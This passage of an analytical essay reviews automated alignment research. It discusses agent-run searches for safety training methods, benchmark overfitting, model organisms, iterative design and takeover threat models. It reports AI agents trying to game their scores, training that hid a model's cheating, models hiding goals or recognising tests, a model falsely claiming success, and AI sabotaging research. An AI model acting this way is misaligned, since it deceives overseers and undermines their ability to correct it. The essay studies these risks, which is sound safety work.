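| Concealing uncertainty | 39% | Science questions | 2 times |
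| Sycophancy | 26% | Repeated pushback on false premises | 2 times |

On all ten held-out tests, the method at the top of the leaderboard did better than no training. Some tests were more demanding than others. The agents working on prompt injection had improved how a model handled text, but the held-out test put the model in charge of tools, which is a considerable change. For privacy and power seeking, Chen and colleagues could not find a separate benchmark, so they held back part of one that the agents were already using.

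The improvements also lasted when the researchers trained the larger models. In Petri audits of up to five turns, the trained models behaved better than the untrained ones for almost every failure. These results are encouraging because nobody had adjusted the methods for the new models. But the largest jump was from three billion parameters to 14 billion, and the most capable commercial models are far larger. Ten successes over that range make another success at 20 billion parameters likely. They are weaker evidence about a model with abilities that none of the tested models had.

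Agents in both studies sometimes tried to game their scores. Chen and colleagues caught attempts in 39 of 1,601 cases (2.4%), and none of the methods they reported came from those cases.

### The comparison with human researchers

Chen and colleagues also collected ideas from 28 people who had each worked on technical AI safety for at least a year and written a paper on at least one of the failures. The participants could spend up to eight hours on each idea, and they submitted 30, covering seven of the ten failures. Chen and colleagues then carried out each idea as described, training the model three times with different random starting points. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours of searching to get ahead.

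On deception, the agents' best method was 20% better than the best human proposal. Anthropic's summary of the study shows a much larger difference because it compares the agents' best work with the average human proposal. The agents' best methods closed 85% of the safety gap on average over several runs, while ideas from six experienced researchers closed an average of 20%.

The researchers were also at a severe disadvantage because they wrote a plan and never saw a result, while the agents tried about 150 methods for most failures and learned from each other's scores. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the check on general abilities and scored above zero. A researcher who could run the experiment again might have quickly fixed such an idea. Chen and colleagues accept that this was not a direct comparison, that taking the highest of 150 noisy scores overstates the agents'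 performance, and that researchers at leading laboratories might have produced better ideas with more time and resources.

Their other experiment with the human ideas is more informative. They gave each of 30 new teams of agents one human idea to start from, and let another 30 teams choose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well. When they gave the five agents in a team five different ideas for preventing jailbreaks, the extra variety was gone after about 20 methods. So the agents got little benefit from an expert's first guess. The experiments didn't measure how much the agents would have gained from an expert who could look at the results and object to them.

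### Searching with one benchmark or several

Each search used three to five benchmarks. To test whether this mattered, Chen and colleagues had one team work on prompt injection with a single benchmark as its target. The winning method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. On a second benchmark for the same failure, it closed 2% of the gap, and on a third it made the model worse by 11.9% of the gap.

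Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment on jailbreaks with three teams of eight agents, each team using a different benchmark. The teams trained and scored 453 methods. All three teams improved their score on their own benchmark, and in one team a typical agent closed about 79% of the gap. But when they tested each team's winner on three measures the team had not seen, the average change was within 0.03 of zero, on a scale from 0 to 1. One of the unseen measures rose and the other two fell. Chen and colleagues say it would have been hard to predict how well each benchmark's winners would generalise.

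This is the best evidence so far for premise 1, that selection by score gives evidence only about conditions like those measured. The benchmarks all tested whether a model complied with disguised harmful requests, so a person might easily have thought them alike. The main searches support a more hopeful reading of the same premise, because methods that had to improve on several different benchmarks usually improved on another one too. A developer can therefore make a score apply to a wider range of conditions by using a wider range of tests, but has to find out by experiment how much wider.

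A higher score also stopped helping beyond a certain point. Chen and colleagues took four methods from different places on the deception leaderboard and audited each with Petri, which rates behaviour from 1 to 10, with lower ratings safer. The untrained model averaged 7.5. A method near the bottom of the leaderboard raised the average to 8.1, and one from the middle lowered it to 5.4. The top method averaged 5.7, and its difference from the middle method could be due to chance.

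The results for prompt injection followed a similar pattern. The rating fell by more than five points from the bottom of the leaderboard to the middle, but by only 0.4 from the middle to the top. Chen and colleagues audited only four methods for each of these two failures, so their results don't show whether progress stops or only slows. Either would fit Goodhart's law, since the scores were useful for identifying bad methods but not for choosing the best of the good ones.

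### Damage that the checks could miss

A model could avoid helping anyone make a weapon by refusing every request, so a search for safety has to guard against making the model useless. Chen and colleagues tested each trained model on 300 general-knowledge questions, 200 arithmetic problems and 200 prompts with precise instructions.

This check allowed a lot of room. They calculated a 95% confidence interval for each score, and a method failed only if the whole interval on one of the three tests lay below that of the untrained model. For a model that gets 70% of 200 questions right, the interval extends about 6.4 points in each direction:

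1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3 / 200) ≈ 0.064

Two such intervals overlap until the scores are nearly 13 points apart, so a model could fall from 70% to 58% and still pass.

Falls of about that size did occur. Instruction-following scores fell in all ten of the main searches, and by between 9.5 and 12 points in five of them. One winning method also lowered its model's arithmetic score by ten points. Any one of these changes could be due to chance, but ten declines out of ten are much less likely to be. If each comparison were an independent coin toss, that would happen about once in 1,000 times. Several searches began with the same untrained model, so the comparisons were not fully independent and the true odds are less extreme. Chen and colleagues accurately say that their check rules out a collapse but does not certify that abilities are unchanged.

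The check also covered only abilities that somebody had thought of. In a later experiment, twelve agents spent a week trying to reduce ten failures at once in a model with 32 billion parameters. The researchers also measured how often the model refused harmless requests. The best method that passed every check scored 21.6 on their combined scale. Another scored 48 and did better on nine of the ten failures, but the model had begun to refuse harmless requests. Of 73 rejected methods, 69 failed for this reason. If nobody had measured refusals, the method that scored 48 would have won. Other side effects could have gone unnoticed, and a longer search would have made the winning method more likely to have them.

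### Training an unfinished version of Claude

In the trial closest to commercial practice, a weaker model improved a stronger one, the reverse of the usual arrangement. Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 improve an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. The early version had received some initial alignment-related training, but not most of what Anthropic normally provides. Claude Sonnet 5 could change only the training data. It had to reduce ten failures at once, and the researchers rejected any method that made one of them significantly worse, increased refusals of harmless requests, or made the model more likely to notice it was being tested.

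In about 60 hours, Claude Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets of training data. The best set closed 65% of the safety gap with about 2,400 examples, which the model had made from simple templates and public data sets. The released version of Claude Opus 4.8, after all of Anthropic's alignment training, closed 72%.

It is impressive to get a result so close to the released model's from so little data. But Petri, the independent test in the ten separate searches, here supplied the score that Claude Sonnet 5 was trying to raise. Two models with similar totals on ten failures may also behave quite differently in other respects, and Chen and colleagues say the finding does not directly apply to alignment overall. They also did not test whether the improvement would survive further training on other tasks, which companies use to improve models at long pieces of work.

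### What the researchers understood

Both studies kept more than the scores. Chen and colleagues have a written description and working code for each of the 1,601 methods, and the description of the winning deception method is clear enough to judge.

According to that account, Gemma-2-2B correctly answers that Canberra is the capital of Australia when asked. But if it is given a passage to continue that says the capital is Sydney, it continues as if that were true. The method first collects the model's own answers to neutral questions, then trains it to give the same answers under pressure, such as the offer of a tip. The main innovation is a set of paired passages that are identical except that one contains a true statement and the other a false one. The model learns to correct the false statement and to continue from the true one. Because only the truth of the statement differs within a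 pair, according to the account, the model has to respond to that difference and cannot just learn to contradict whatever it reads.

This idea is sensible, and somewhat like a controlled experiment, but it is a claim about what happens inside the network, which the search did not test. The false statements came from short fixed lists, including 16 capital cities and ten chemical symbols, so the model might have learned a habit that works mainly for simple facts. The method's success on DeceptionBench is evidence against the narrowest version of this worry, but does not show that the model now responds to truth in general. Researchers could learn more by retraining the model without the true passages, or by planting falsehoods of a very different kind.

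The best human proposal for deception rested on the same core idea, training the model to answer under pressure as it does without it. Its author thought the important refinement was to concentrate on questions where the model had changed its answer under pressure. Both proposals have a persuasive rationale, but Chen and colleagues did not run the experiments that would separate the effect of the shared idea from that of either refinement.

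In an ablation on sycophancy, they repeated the search three times, each time forbidding the agents to use certain techniques, and compared the best results with those of the original search.

| What the agents could use | Gap closed |
|---|---|
| Training on example answers, from public data only | 6.0% |
| Training on example answers, from any permitted source | 4.5% |
| The same, plus self-distillation | 18.7% |
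| Any permitted technique | 26.4% |

Self-distillation trains the model to match the probabilities that a copy of itself assigns to each possible next word, whereas ordinary training has it reproduce one fixed answer. Adding self-distillation closed far more of the gap than any change in the data. Most of the remaining difference seems to come from activation steering, which adjusts the copy's internal signals to make it less sycophantic and therefore a better teacher.

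The researchers could not have learned this from a leaderboard alone. They know what the result depends on, and so what they could safely change. But the evidence comes from one failure in one model, with a single run under each restriction, and they measured only the benchmarks that the agents were trying to improve. It explains what raised the score, but not why the improvement carried over to the held-out test.

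Wen and colleagues' agents ran ablations without being asked and usually removed parts of a method that made no difference. In the later stages of the search, their scores kept rising while their methods became no more complicated. Most of their ideas seemed simple and intuitive to Wen and colleagues, who call a few of the others alien. One of these was to keep only half of the teacher's labels, chosen by a mixture of four measures that included how well each label agreed with those of similar examples. Each measure makes sense on its own, but it is less obvious why this mixture should work.

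Wen and colleagues expect agents rewarded only for outcomes to produce ideas that are harder to verify, and in its summary, Anthropic warns of an "alien science" whose results people could no longer check. Chen and colleagues' agents already produced more complicated methods as each search went on, but these did no better than simpler ones from the same stage.

Wen and colleagues suggest training agents to make their work legible. That would help, but legibility is a proxy too. Agents rewarded for accounts that people find clear could learn to write clear accounts that don't give the real reason their methods work. A harder standard, which neither study used, would be to ask each agent to predict what will happen when someone removes part of its method or tries it on a different model, and to reward the agents whose predictions come true.

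### Searches that did lead to understanding

Premise 4, that purely empirical search does not produce understanding, has some exceptions. Dharna and colleagues describe FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system in which a language model writes short programs and a second program scores them. The researchers applied it to the problem of finding the largest possible set of points in a many-dimensional grid with no three on a line. Reading one of the high-scoring programs, they noticed that it treated coordinates alike if their positions had the same remainder after division by four, so the solution had a symmetry nobody had expected. They restricted the search to solutions with that symmetry and soon made the largest improvement in 20 years to the known lower limit on the maximum size of such sets.

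The physicist Mario Krenn had a similar experience in 2014 with a program that assembled simulated experiments from standard optical parts. He wanted it to find complex forms of entanglement, a quantum link between particles, and thought the equipment he had allowed could produce at most nine dimensions of it (3 × 3). The program found an arrangement with ten. After several days of discussion, Krenn and his supervisor worked out that the light could have come from either of two crystals, and that this uncertainty supplied the extra dimension. They then extended the idea to many other experiments by hand. Later they found a connection with graph theory, the mathematics of networks, which led to further discoveries.

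In both cases the search found a surprising winner, which people then studied and explained. The winners were worth studying because they did something nobody could explain, and because an explanation, once found, applied well beyond them.

Alignment researchers can also study their highest-scoring results, but those are harder to study. A mathematician can read a FunSearch program line by line, and every part in Krenn's experiments obeys known laws of optics. Researchers can read a training method in the same way, which is why Wen and colleagues could work out where two of theirs had gone wrong. But the method produces a network of billions of numbers, some of which the training has changed. Someone who understands every line of the method may still not know how the network will behave in a situation unlike any in its training.

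## When errors cannot be found and corrected in time

Premise 2 is that an alignment guarantee must cover conditions developers have not measured or cannot safely measure. Optimists reply that developers who release AI systems gradually and fix each fault as it appears will have measured most of those conditions by the time they matter.

This works for errors with three properties:

- An error is *visible* if somebody notices it soon enough to act.
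- It is *survivable* if the people who could correct it, and their means of doing so, are still there afterwards.
- It is *informative* if what people learn from it also applies to the next case.

Steamboat boilers met all three conditions. Explosions were obvious, other engineers survived to build better boilers, and each new boiler worked much like the one before it.

### Petrol and space probes

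The harm from leaded petrol was hard to see. Wentworth (2022), in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, points out that the petrol made engines run more smoothly, and that only a large test lasting decades would have revealed the damage to people's health. Selling it to the public amounted to running that test. Doctors still recognised the danger early because they already knew what lead does to the body. They warned about exhaust fumes soon after several workers at a New Jersey plant that made the additive died of lead poisoning in 1924.

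An error can also destroy the means of correcting it. *Irretrievability or Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (Yudkowsky, 2026) gives the example of NASA's Viking 1 Mars lander, which engineers had built to accept new software by radio so that they could repair it from Earth. In November 1982 they sent an update to protect its ageing battery. The update overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, and the lander never received another signal. One reader objected that more careful work on Earth would have prevented the mistake. That may be true, but the engineers would have had to find the error before sending the update, because they could not repair it afterwards.

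Yudkowsky's other space example is Mars Observer, an $813 million probe that NASA lost contact with in 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit. The best guess is that fuel and oxidiser vapours leaked past a valve during the 11-month flight and exploded when the engine restarted. NASA had learned a great deal from errors on earlier probes and understood the chemistry well, but those probes were different, and no test on Earth had reproduced 11 months of slow leakage without gravity.

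### Problems that nobody sees

Wentworth argues that if developers can handle alignment by trying designs, seeing what goes wrong and trying again, people will probably survive advanced AI. He concludes that the greatest danger lies wherever that cycle breaks down, and that safety researchers should concentrate there. His argument does not show that the cycle will break down.

Errors could go uncorrected if AI suddenly became much more capable, or if a model behaved well in order to deceive its developers. Wentworth is more interested in ordinary causes. Suppose a software executive pays programmers to reduce error messages on a dashboard. The programmers may fix a few faults, but they will also stop the software from reporting errors, so it will fail silently.

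Wentworth thinks that reinforcement learning from human feedback has the same defect. In this common training method, people rate a model's answers, and training makes highly rated kinds of answer more likely. Training does not penalise faults that the raters overlook. Suppose a model begins with 100 kinds of fault, raters can recognise 80 of them, and training removes 76 of those. The model is much better, but raters can recognise only four of the 24 remaining kinds, or a sixth, down from four-fifths at the start. A developer who relies on their reports will miss the other 20.

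Training can also hide a previously visible fault. Carlsmith cites an experiment by Baker and colleagues (2025), who trained a model not to express bad intentions in its written reasoning. The training concealed the model's cheating without removing it.

Sometimes people do not know what to look for. Wentworth imagines asking a future AI to design a cheap fusion generator for a garage. The generator works perfectly, and its owner shares the plans. Nobody has asked whether the generator would be easy to turn into a bomb, and testing how well it generates power would not lead anyone to ask.

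An AI could suggest questions to ask, but people may be unable to judge its suggestions. A medieval lord who had never heard of gunpowder might see an enemy mixing dung, charcoal and brimstone. If one adviser told him that the powder would explode and another that it gave visions of distant places, he would not know enough to choose between them. He could find out by making some, but he would be following a procedure he did not understand, from an adviser he could not trust, and the mixture might explode while he made it.

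Wentworth also quotes the alignment researcher Paul Christiano on a limit of trial and error. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try different kinds of persuasion and see which ones work. Helping Bob decide whether he *should* vote for Alice requires understanding what makes a decision good, because his vote doesn't show whether he decided well. An AI that people rate on its helpfulness might learn to persuade them that it has helped.

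### Bringing hidden problems to light

If researchers can expose a hidden problem while models are still weak, they can work on it by trial and error. One way is to build *model organisms*, which are models that researchers deliberately train to have a particular fault. Hubinger (2025), in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, recommends them because researchers know which fault they planted and can check whether a treatment removes it. Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, expects that the best evidence for some future training methods will have to come from such tests. The tests will be informative only to the extent that the planted fault resembles the natural one.

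Researchers can also use interpretability tools to examine a model's internal workings. A more capable model may become better at behaving well during a test, but Hubinger sees no similar reason why it should become better at not *thinking* about the test.

Developers can make a lie detector unreliable by training against it. If they train a model until the detector stops going off, the model may still tell lies that the detector misses. Carlsmith points out that using the detector only to check a model is very different. Checking puts less pressure on the detector, although developers who keep discarding models until one passes are still selecting for whatever the detector misses.

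Harms (2025), in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?*, tests Wentworth's argument on an imaginary AI called Yunna. It has roughly the abilities of a thousand very clever people, its makers have trained it to accept correction, and specialists monitor its thoughts. Harms guesses that a sudden jump in ability has a 25% chance of causing disaster, deception a 50% chance, and confusion about what the makers really want a 70% chance. If these are independent, the chance of avoiding all three is

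0.75 × 0.5 × 0.3 ≈ 0.11

Harms considers the project reckless but not certain to fail, whereas Wentworth thinks failure is certain. The 11% estimate is very rough and assumes that the three problems are independent. If whatever prevented confusion always prevented the other two problems too, the chance of success would be 30%.

Wentworth replied that training could reward Yunna for *appearing* to search its own mind for faults, which may be easier than really searching. Harms compared the problem to teaching algebra. If a student keeps solving harder equations with the teacher out of the room, and can explain the principles, the teacher eventually has good reason to believe the student understands. Wentworth answered that people who use something easy to observe as evidence of something hidden are usually wrong about how the two are connected, and would do better to ignore that evidence.

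That is too pessimistic as a general rule, since doctors and physicists routinely study hidden things through visible ones. But they can usually explain how the two are connected and check that connection in another way. A teacher knows from experience with many students how they cheat, but nobody has that kind of experience with an AI like Yunna.

### What people can learn before a critical step

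In the 2022 essay *AGI Ruin*, MIRI's Yudkowsky warned that people would have to get alignment right on the "first critical try", without the unlimited retries that science usually has. The essay made that phrase well known.

MIRI (the Machine Intelligence Research Institute) is a research group that has long been pessimistic about AI. Carlsmith's earlier essay *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment* (2024) defines the critical try as the first time AI could kill or disempower everyone if it tried. From then on, people's safety depends on what the AI chooses to do.

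Christiano (2022), in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, accepts that alignment has to be right on the first critical try, but holds that people can learn about it from earlier experiments and failures. Carlsmith gives the example of the Moon landing, which succeeded the first time because engineers had learned enough from similar but less dangerous work. A critical try also may not be worrying. Taking a sip from a newly opened bottle of water is a critical try because the water could contain a deadly poison, but this is extremely unlikely.

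Yudkowsky's 2026 essay accepts that people can learn from weaker AI systems but doubts that they can learn enough. Lending a trustee ten dollars cannot show whether he is safe with a billion, because a thief has good reason to return the ten. Carlsmith's example points the other way: he can be confident that his acquaintance Bob will not stab him with a butcher's knife, even if he has never seen Bob hold one.

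Both examples are sound, but they differ in what changes between the test and the critical case. A billion dollars gives the trustee a new reason to steal, whereas a knife gives Bob no new reason to attack, and Carlsmith knows a lot about Bob and about people in general. An AI that gained the power to escape human control might be like Bob or like the trustee, depending on what it wanted, which developers are still trying to find out.

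Developers may be able to avoid some critical tries. Carlsmith suggests keeping the rest of the world strong enough that no single AI could take over. But people may need other powerful AI systems to do this, and those systems might be able to take over together even if none of them could alone.

### Is alignment as hard as building a steam engine?

Chris Olah, a researcher at Anthropic, drew a graph of how hard alignment might be. Its levels of difficulty include building a steam engine, carrying out the Apollo programme, and solving P versus NP, a famous problem in computer science. Hubinger uses the graph to explain why he is pleased with current models but worried about later ones.

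Hubinger thinks alignment is about as hard as building a steam engine if developers only have to train away bad behaviour that they can easily detect, and he expects them to succeed in that case. But he thinks it could be as hard as the Apollo program, because developers have not yet faced the hardest parts. In late 2025, people could still understand what a model was doing by reading a record of its work, and the written reasoning of models that had gone wrong often revealed the problem. Hubinger expects later models to hide their faults better and to do work too complex for people to check.

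Hubinger's greatest concern is training on long tasks in the real world, such as running a company. An AI that pursues a goal for months may do better if it gathers money and influence and avoids being switched off. In early 2024 he put the chance of catastrophe from this kind of training at 20–25%, and nearly two years later he thought developers had barely begun to encounter the problem. Experience had made him less worried that models might become misaligned just by learning to predict text, and he had lowered his estimate for that from 5–10% to 1–5%. Jan Leike, another alignment researcher at Anthropic, told Transformer in *No, alignment isn't solved* that researchers were still working "on easy mode" because models were not yet really superhuman.

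*If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* objects that building even a steam engine would be frightening if nobody could rebuild it after a failure. Thomas Savery patented a steam pump in 1698, and later inventors spent decades improving on it. In 1769 Nicolas-Joseph Cugnot built a steam vehicle without brakes and is said to have crashed it into a wall. Pumps don't move, so in 70 years of working with them nobody had needed to think about brakes. Cugnot's mistake did little harm, but a similar oversight in designing a superintelligent AI could kill everyone.

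Some readers replied that Olah's scale already allows for this, because a steam-engine problem is by definition one that people need not solve the first time. This defines the label but leaves open whether alignment fits it, and the number of attempts people get is separate from how hard each attempt is.

Another reply was that AI development is continuous, since developers train many smaller models before a larger one. Yudkowsky answers a similar point with Germany's 1940 invasion of France. The German army crossed the border one unit after another, but France could not rebuild its defences between the first unit and the second. Gradual change helps only if people can correct their mistakes faster than the situation changes. If developers need six months to find and repair a fault, and a new generation of models appears every three months, two more generations will have arrived by the time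 they finish.

### Judging evidence that nobody can mark

Bowkis and colleagues think developers could badly misjudge the chance that a new AI is secretly pursuing its own goal, even if every AI agent doing the research was trying to help. Developers have to judge what proxies imply about something they cannot measure directly, and combine many results that may be wrong for the same reason. People are systematically unreliable at both kinds of judgement, and so are agents that learn from people's ratings.

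Bowkis and colleagues call a task "fuzzy" if it has no clear standard of success. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to supervise. For example, anyone can tell whether a photograph contains a bus, even without being able to define one. Fuzzy tasks are hard to supervise when human judgement on them is systematically flawed, as it is when deciding what an experiment on a small model implies about a much larger one.

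Scientists have made this sort of mistake before. In the nineteenth century most physicists believed that light travelled through an invisible substance called the aether. Albert Michelson and Edward Morley failed to detect it in 1887, but physicists gave up the idea only after Einstein published his special theory of relativity in 1905. Being wrong for decades was tolerable because nothing terrible happened in the meantime.

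### Five checks that fail together

Combining evidence can go wrong even if nobody has made a mistake in any single study. Suppose that developers run five checks on a model, and that each misses a serious flaw 10% of the time. If the checks are independent, the chance that all five miss it is

0.1⁵ = 0.00001

or one in 100,000. Now suppose that all five rely on one assumption, for example that the model cannot tell when someone is testing it. If there is a 5% chance that the assumption is false, and in that case every check misses the flaw, the chance becomes

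0.05 + 0.95 × 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.05

which is 5,000 times as high. More checks of the same kind hardly help.

| Number of checks | Chance that all miss the flaw if independent | Chance with the shared assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 14.5% |
| 2 | 1% | 6% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 5% |
| 10 | 0.00000001% | 5% |

A sixth check that also missed 10% of flaws but did not rely on the assumption would reduce the 5% to 0.5%. Adding any number of checks that relied on the assumption would reduce it by less.

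The difference matters to the final estimate. Suppose that developers initially think there is a 20% chance that the model has the flaw, and that a sound model always passes. After five clean results, which look identical in both cases, they should put the chance at about one in 400,000 if the checks are independent, but at about one in 81 if the checks share the assumption.

Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten papers that all suggest a new AI is safe, but all depend on the same theory of how such models behave. Some shared assumptions are easy to spot, such as when two papers use the same technique, but others matter only when the AI changes. If a new model learned to manipulate its own training, every paper that had ruled this out would become unreliable at once.

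### Why automation might make this worse

Human researchers also share assumptions and overlook mistakes, but Bowkis and colleagues expect AI agents' errors to be harder to catch, partly because training rewards agents for work that people approve of. Such training makes the mistakes that reviewers notice rarer, so most of the remaining mistakes are ones that reviewers miss.

Agents may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for. For example, an agent might save a test for hidden goals as "scheming_test.py", and the model being tested could see the name. Copies of an agent share its training and probably its blind spots, so 100 copies that agree may provide little more evidence than one. Agents can produce research faster than people can read it, and some of their arguments may eventually be too difficult for anyone to follow.

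If agents begin to design the benchmarks as well as the methods, one bad benchmark could distort all the research that uses it. Bowkis and colleagues note that models already misreport their work on hard tasks. GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29% of cases when given impossible coding problems.

Anthropic answers that its searches for ways to reduce alignment failures were comparatively safe to automate, because an objective benchmark scored the results instead of a fallible person. This is a fair defence of the searches, but somebody still has to judge what the scores imply about a model in use. *Automation collapse* similarly argues that people who validate automated alignment research by testing it will still have to assure its safety themselves.

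### Carlsmith's case for automating the research

Carlsmith thinks developers have a real chance of automating alignment research safely and should try very hard to do so. AI may soon speed up the development of more capable AI, and human safety researchers are too few and too slow to keep pace. Developers could aim first for an AI that does alignment research as well as the best human experts and that people can trust to do it, rather than for a safe superintelligence. Such an AI should be no harder to build and would help with everything that followed.

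Much of Carlsmith's optimism concerns research that people can check by experiment. He compares it with physics and biology, in which experts have a good record of recognising sound work even when no single metric measures its quality. Alignment researchers have an advantage over biologists because they can examine every part of a model and run experiments at computer speed.

He is less hopeful about what he calls conceptual research, such as judging an overall safety strategy, where people can do little except think and argue. But he believes automated experiments could improve how people judge such work. For example, researchers could keep recent string theory results out of an AI's training data, then test whether physicists from other fields arrive at the right results with the AI's help. Or they could plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and test whether a debate between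 two AI systems helps readers find them.

Experiments of this kind would measure how often a method of supervision fails when the answer is known. Bowkis and colleagues recommend similar experiments, so the two sides agree on much of the work. They disagree about how far developers can get before they need difficult judgements that no experiment can check. Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that developers can build the first trustworthy AI researcher mostly through ordinary experimental research. Bowkis and colleagues think difficult judgements arise from the beginning, even in choosing which bad behaviours an automated test should look for. Carlsmith does accept that a safety case has to combine different kinds of evidence into one estimate of risk, and shared assumptions cause errors at that step.

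His plan also has to deal with AI systems that might deliberately sabotage the research they do. He suggests that early systems may have no hidden goals, that developers may be able to detect and remove such goals, or that developers could use untrusted systems only for work people can check thoroughly. He finds the last option frightening and would want it to be temporary. He also thinks the plan could fail simply because companies don't give it enough time, money or computing power.

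### Which failures trial and error can fix

The three conditions separate alignment failures that developers can safely learn from in use from those they cannot.

| Failure | Visible? | Survivable? | Informative? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot flatters users or invents facts | Yes, if someone checks its answers | Usually | Yes, for similar models |
| A coding agent cheats on a task with a known answer | Usually | Yes, if its access is limited | Partly, as abler agents may cheat differently |
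| An AI researcher makes a subtle mistake in a safety estimate | Often not | Only if someone finds it before release | Only once someone finds it |
| A model hides a goal and recognises tests | Not from its behaviour in tests | While it is too weak to do great harm | Uncertain, as abler models may hide goals better |
| A very capable AI tries to take control | Perhaps too late | Not if it succeeds | No, if nobody is left to use the lesson |

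Premise 2 is therefore weak for a system such as the household-appliance assistant. Its developers can release it to a few people, watch for mistakes and extend the guarantee as they learn. The premise holds for an AI that could do irreversible harm, because the guarantee has to cover situations where the AI could do that harm, and developers cannot create those situations to see what happens.

In intermediate cases, developers have some control over which conditions hold. They can use interpretability tools to make a hidden goal easier to see, and limit what an agent can reach so that its mistakes are survivable. They can also make each new model only slightly more capable than the last, so that one model's faults are a better guide to the next model's. But even a small increase in ability could let a model recognise when it is being tested, and nobody yet knows how to predict which increase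 will do so.

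## What a guarantee needs: proof, mechanism or theory

When developers cannot safely create the conditions they worry about, they need another reason to believe a model would behave well in them. They could prove it mathematically, find the mechanism inside the model that produces its behaviour, or work from a general theory of how training shapes models. An automated search might help with any of these, and it might find a proof on its own.

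### Proof without understanding

Chess players have guarantees that nobody understands. By working backwards from checkmate, programmers have calculated the result of perfect play for every position with seven or fewer pieces. In one of these positions, the stronger side can force a win in 549 moves. No grandmaster can explain what most of those moves achieve, but the result is certain because the program considered every possible reply. Jeannot (2026) notes in *The Industrialization of Research* that grandmasters cannot always explain an ordinary chess engine's moves either, and trust them because the engine wins. Unlike an exhaustive calculation, a long run of wins cannot rule out a position that the engine misjudges.

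In 2026 mathematicians saw the same separation in their own research. On 8 September OpenAI announced that its AI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize Problem. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. The problem asks whether a smooth flow can develop a singularity, where the solution breaks down, and the answer is yes. OpenAI released a written proof and a version in Lean, a programming language with a checker that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the ones before.

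De Toffoli and Duede (2026), in *After Math*, use this case to distinguish two notions of proof. A logical proof is one that a mechanical procedure can check. An intelligible proof gives people ideas that they can grasp, share and use to make further progress. Logical proofs used to be intelligible too, because no mathematician could write an enormously complicated one without first grasping some of the ideas behind it. They accepted that the Lean version makes the Navier–Stokes result certain, but doubted that mathematicians had yet received an intelligible proof of it.

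Three days after the announcement, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the highest prize in mathematics, protested in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), which Terence Tao posted on his blog. They call solving problems only a "tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. Their complaint is close to Goodhart's law. Mathematicians could measure their progress by the famous problems they solved because a solution had always been a sure sign of new insight. Once AI companies began to aim at the solutions themselves, a solution no longer showed that anyone had learned anything.

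OpenAI conceded some of this in October in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, which calls the company's newest manuscripts "raw research data" and describes how outside experts would organise groups to make sense of them. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, was less worried. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), he points out that mathematicians have changed their minds before about what counts as a proof, and that some human proofs already run to thousands of pages, more than any one person can absorb.

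For a safety guarantee, the medallists' complaint matters less than what they do not dispute. A guarantee requires only that a claim be true in cases nobody has tested, and a theorem about all whole numbers covers infinitely many such cases. Proof is therefore a clear exception to premise 3, that only understanding can justify extending a claim beyond tested conditions. It is also an exception to premise 1, that selection by score gives evidence only about conditions like those measured. A program with no understanding of why any proof should work could generate a million candidates and keep the one that the checker accepts. The checker tests validity directly rather than through a proxy, so the result holds for every case that the theorem covers.

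In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough for any flat map, using a computer to check more cases than a person could. *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (Heidari and Mohseni, 2026) describes a debate over whether Appel and Haken had proved the theorem or merely shown it to be true. Mathematicians came to accept the proof partly because people had designed its strategy and could understand the program. An AI-generated proof may have no strategy that a person understands, in which case anyone who relies on the proof has to rely on the program that checks it.

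### What people still have to check

The checker can confirm that a proof establishes a statement, but people have to confirm that it is the statement they wanted. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) illustrates this with a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that Lean accepts as a well-formed statement:

for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ

The statement looks right but is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Nobody could therefore prove it. A misstatement that happens to be true would be more dangerous. If someone had typed a second condition, n ≤ 2, no number would satisfy both conditions, and the checker would accept a one-line proof.

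Some mismatches are less obvious. Of the 290 theorems that OpenAI released with Lean code in October, Xena counts about 38 whose code does not even state the paper's main result. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which had been open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise. A statement can also be too long to check easily. The AI company Axiom produced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Xena had not met anyone who claimed to have checked those definitions carefully. Xena considered the proof itself the best evidence that they were correct, presumably because a wrong definition would probably have made the theorem false.

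Someone who relies on a checked proof therefore needs to know what the theorem means, but not why it is true. Cohn (2026) argues in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* that this makes understanding and usefulness inseparable, because people who lack crucial understanding cannot work out what to ask. This claim seems too strong for chess endings and whole numbers, where experts can agree on the question without knowing the answer. It is much more convincing for AI safety, where people have struggled to say exactly what they want.

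### Proving that an AI system is safe

Engineers can already prove some facts about small neural networks. Suppose that one unit in a network receives two inputs, a and b, each between 0 and 1, and computes

output = max(0, 2a − b)

The largest possible value of 2a − b is 2, when a is 1 and b is 0, so the output can never exceed 2. This short argument covers infinitely many inputs. An engineer can repeat it layer by layer to find limits for a whole network, but the limits soon become too loose to be useful. For example, if two units both compute max(0, a) and a third subtracts one result from the other, the answer is always 0. The layer-by-layer method treats the two results as independent, so it shows only that the answer lies between −1 and 1. Methods that track how units depend on each other need far more computing.

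In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues used a more exact method on experimental networks for preventing aircraft collisions, each with 300 units. They proved, for example, that one of a network's outputs stayed within a limit whenever the other aircraft was distant and much slower. Five numbers described each encounter, so the researchers could define "distant" and "much slower" exactly. Nobody can define deception that way from a language model's input and output alone, because whether a reply deceives someone depends on what is true and what that person already believes.

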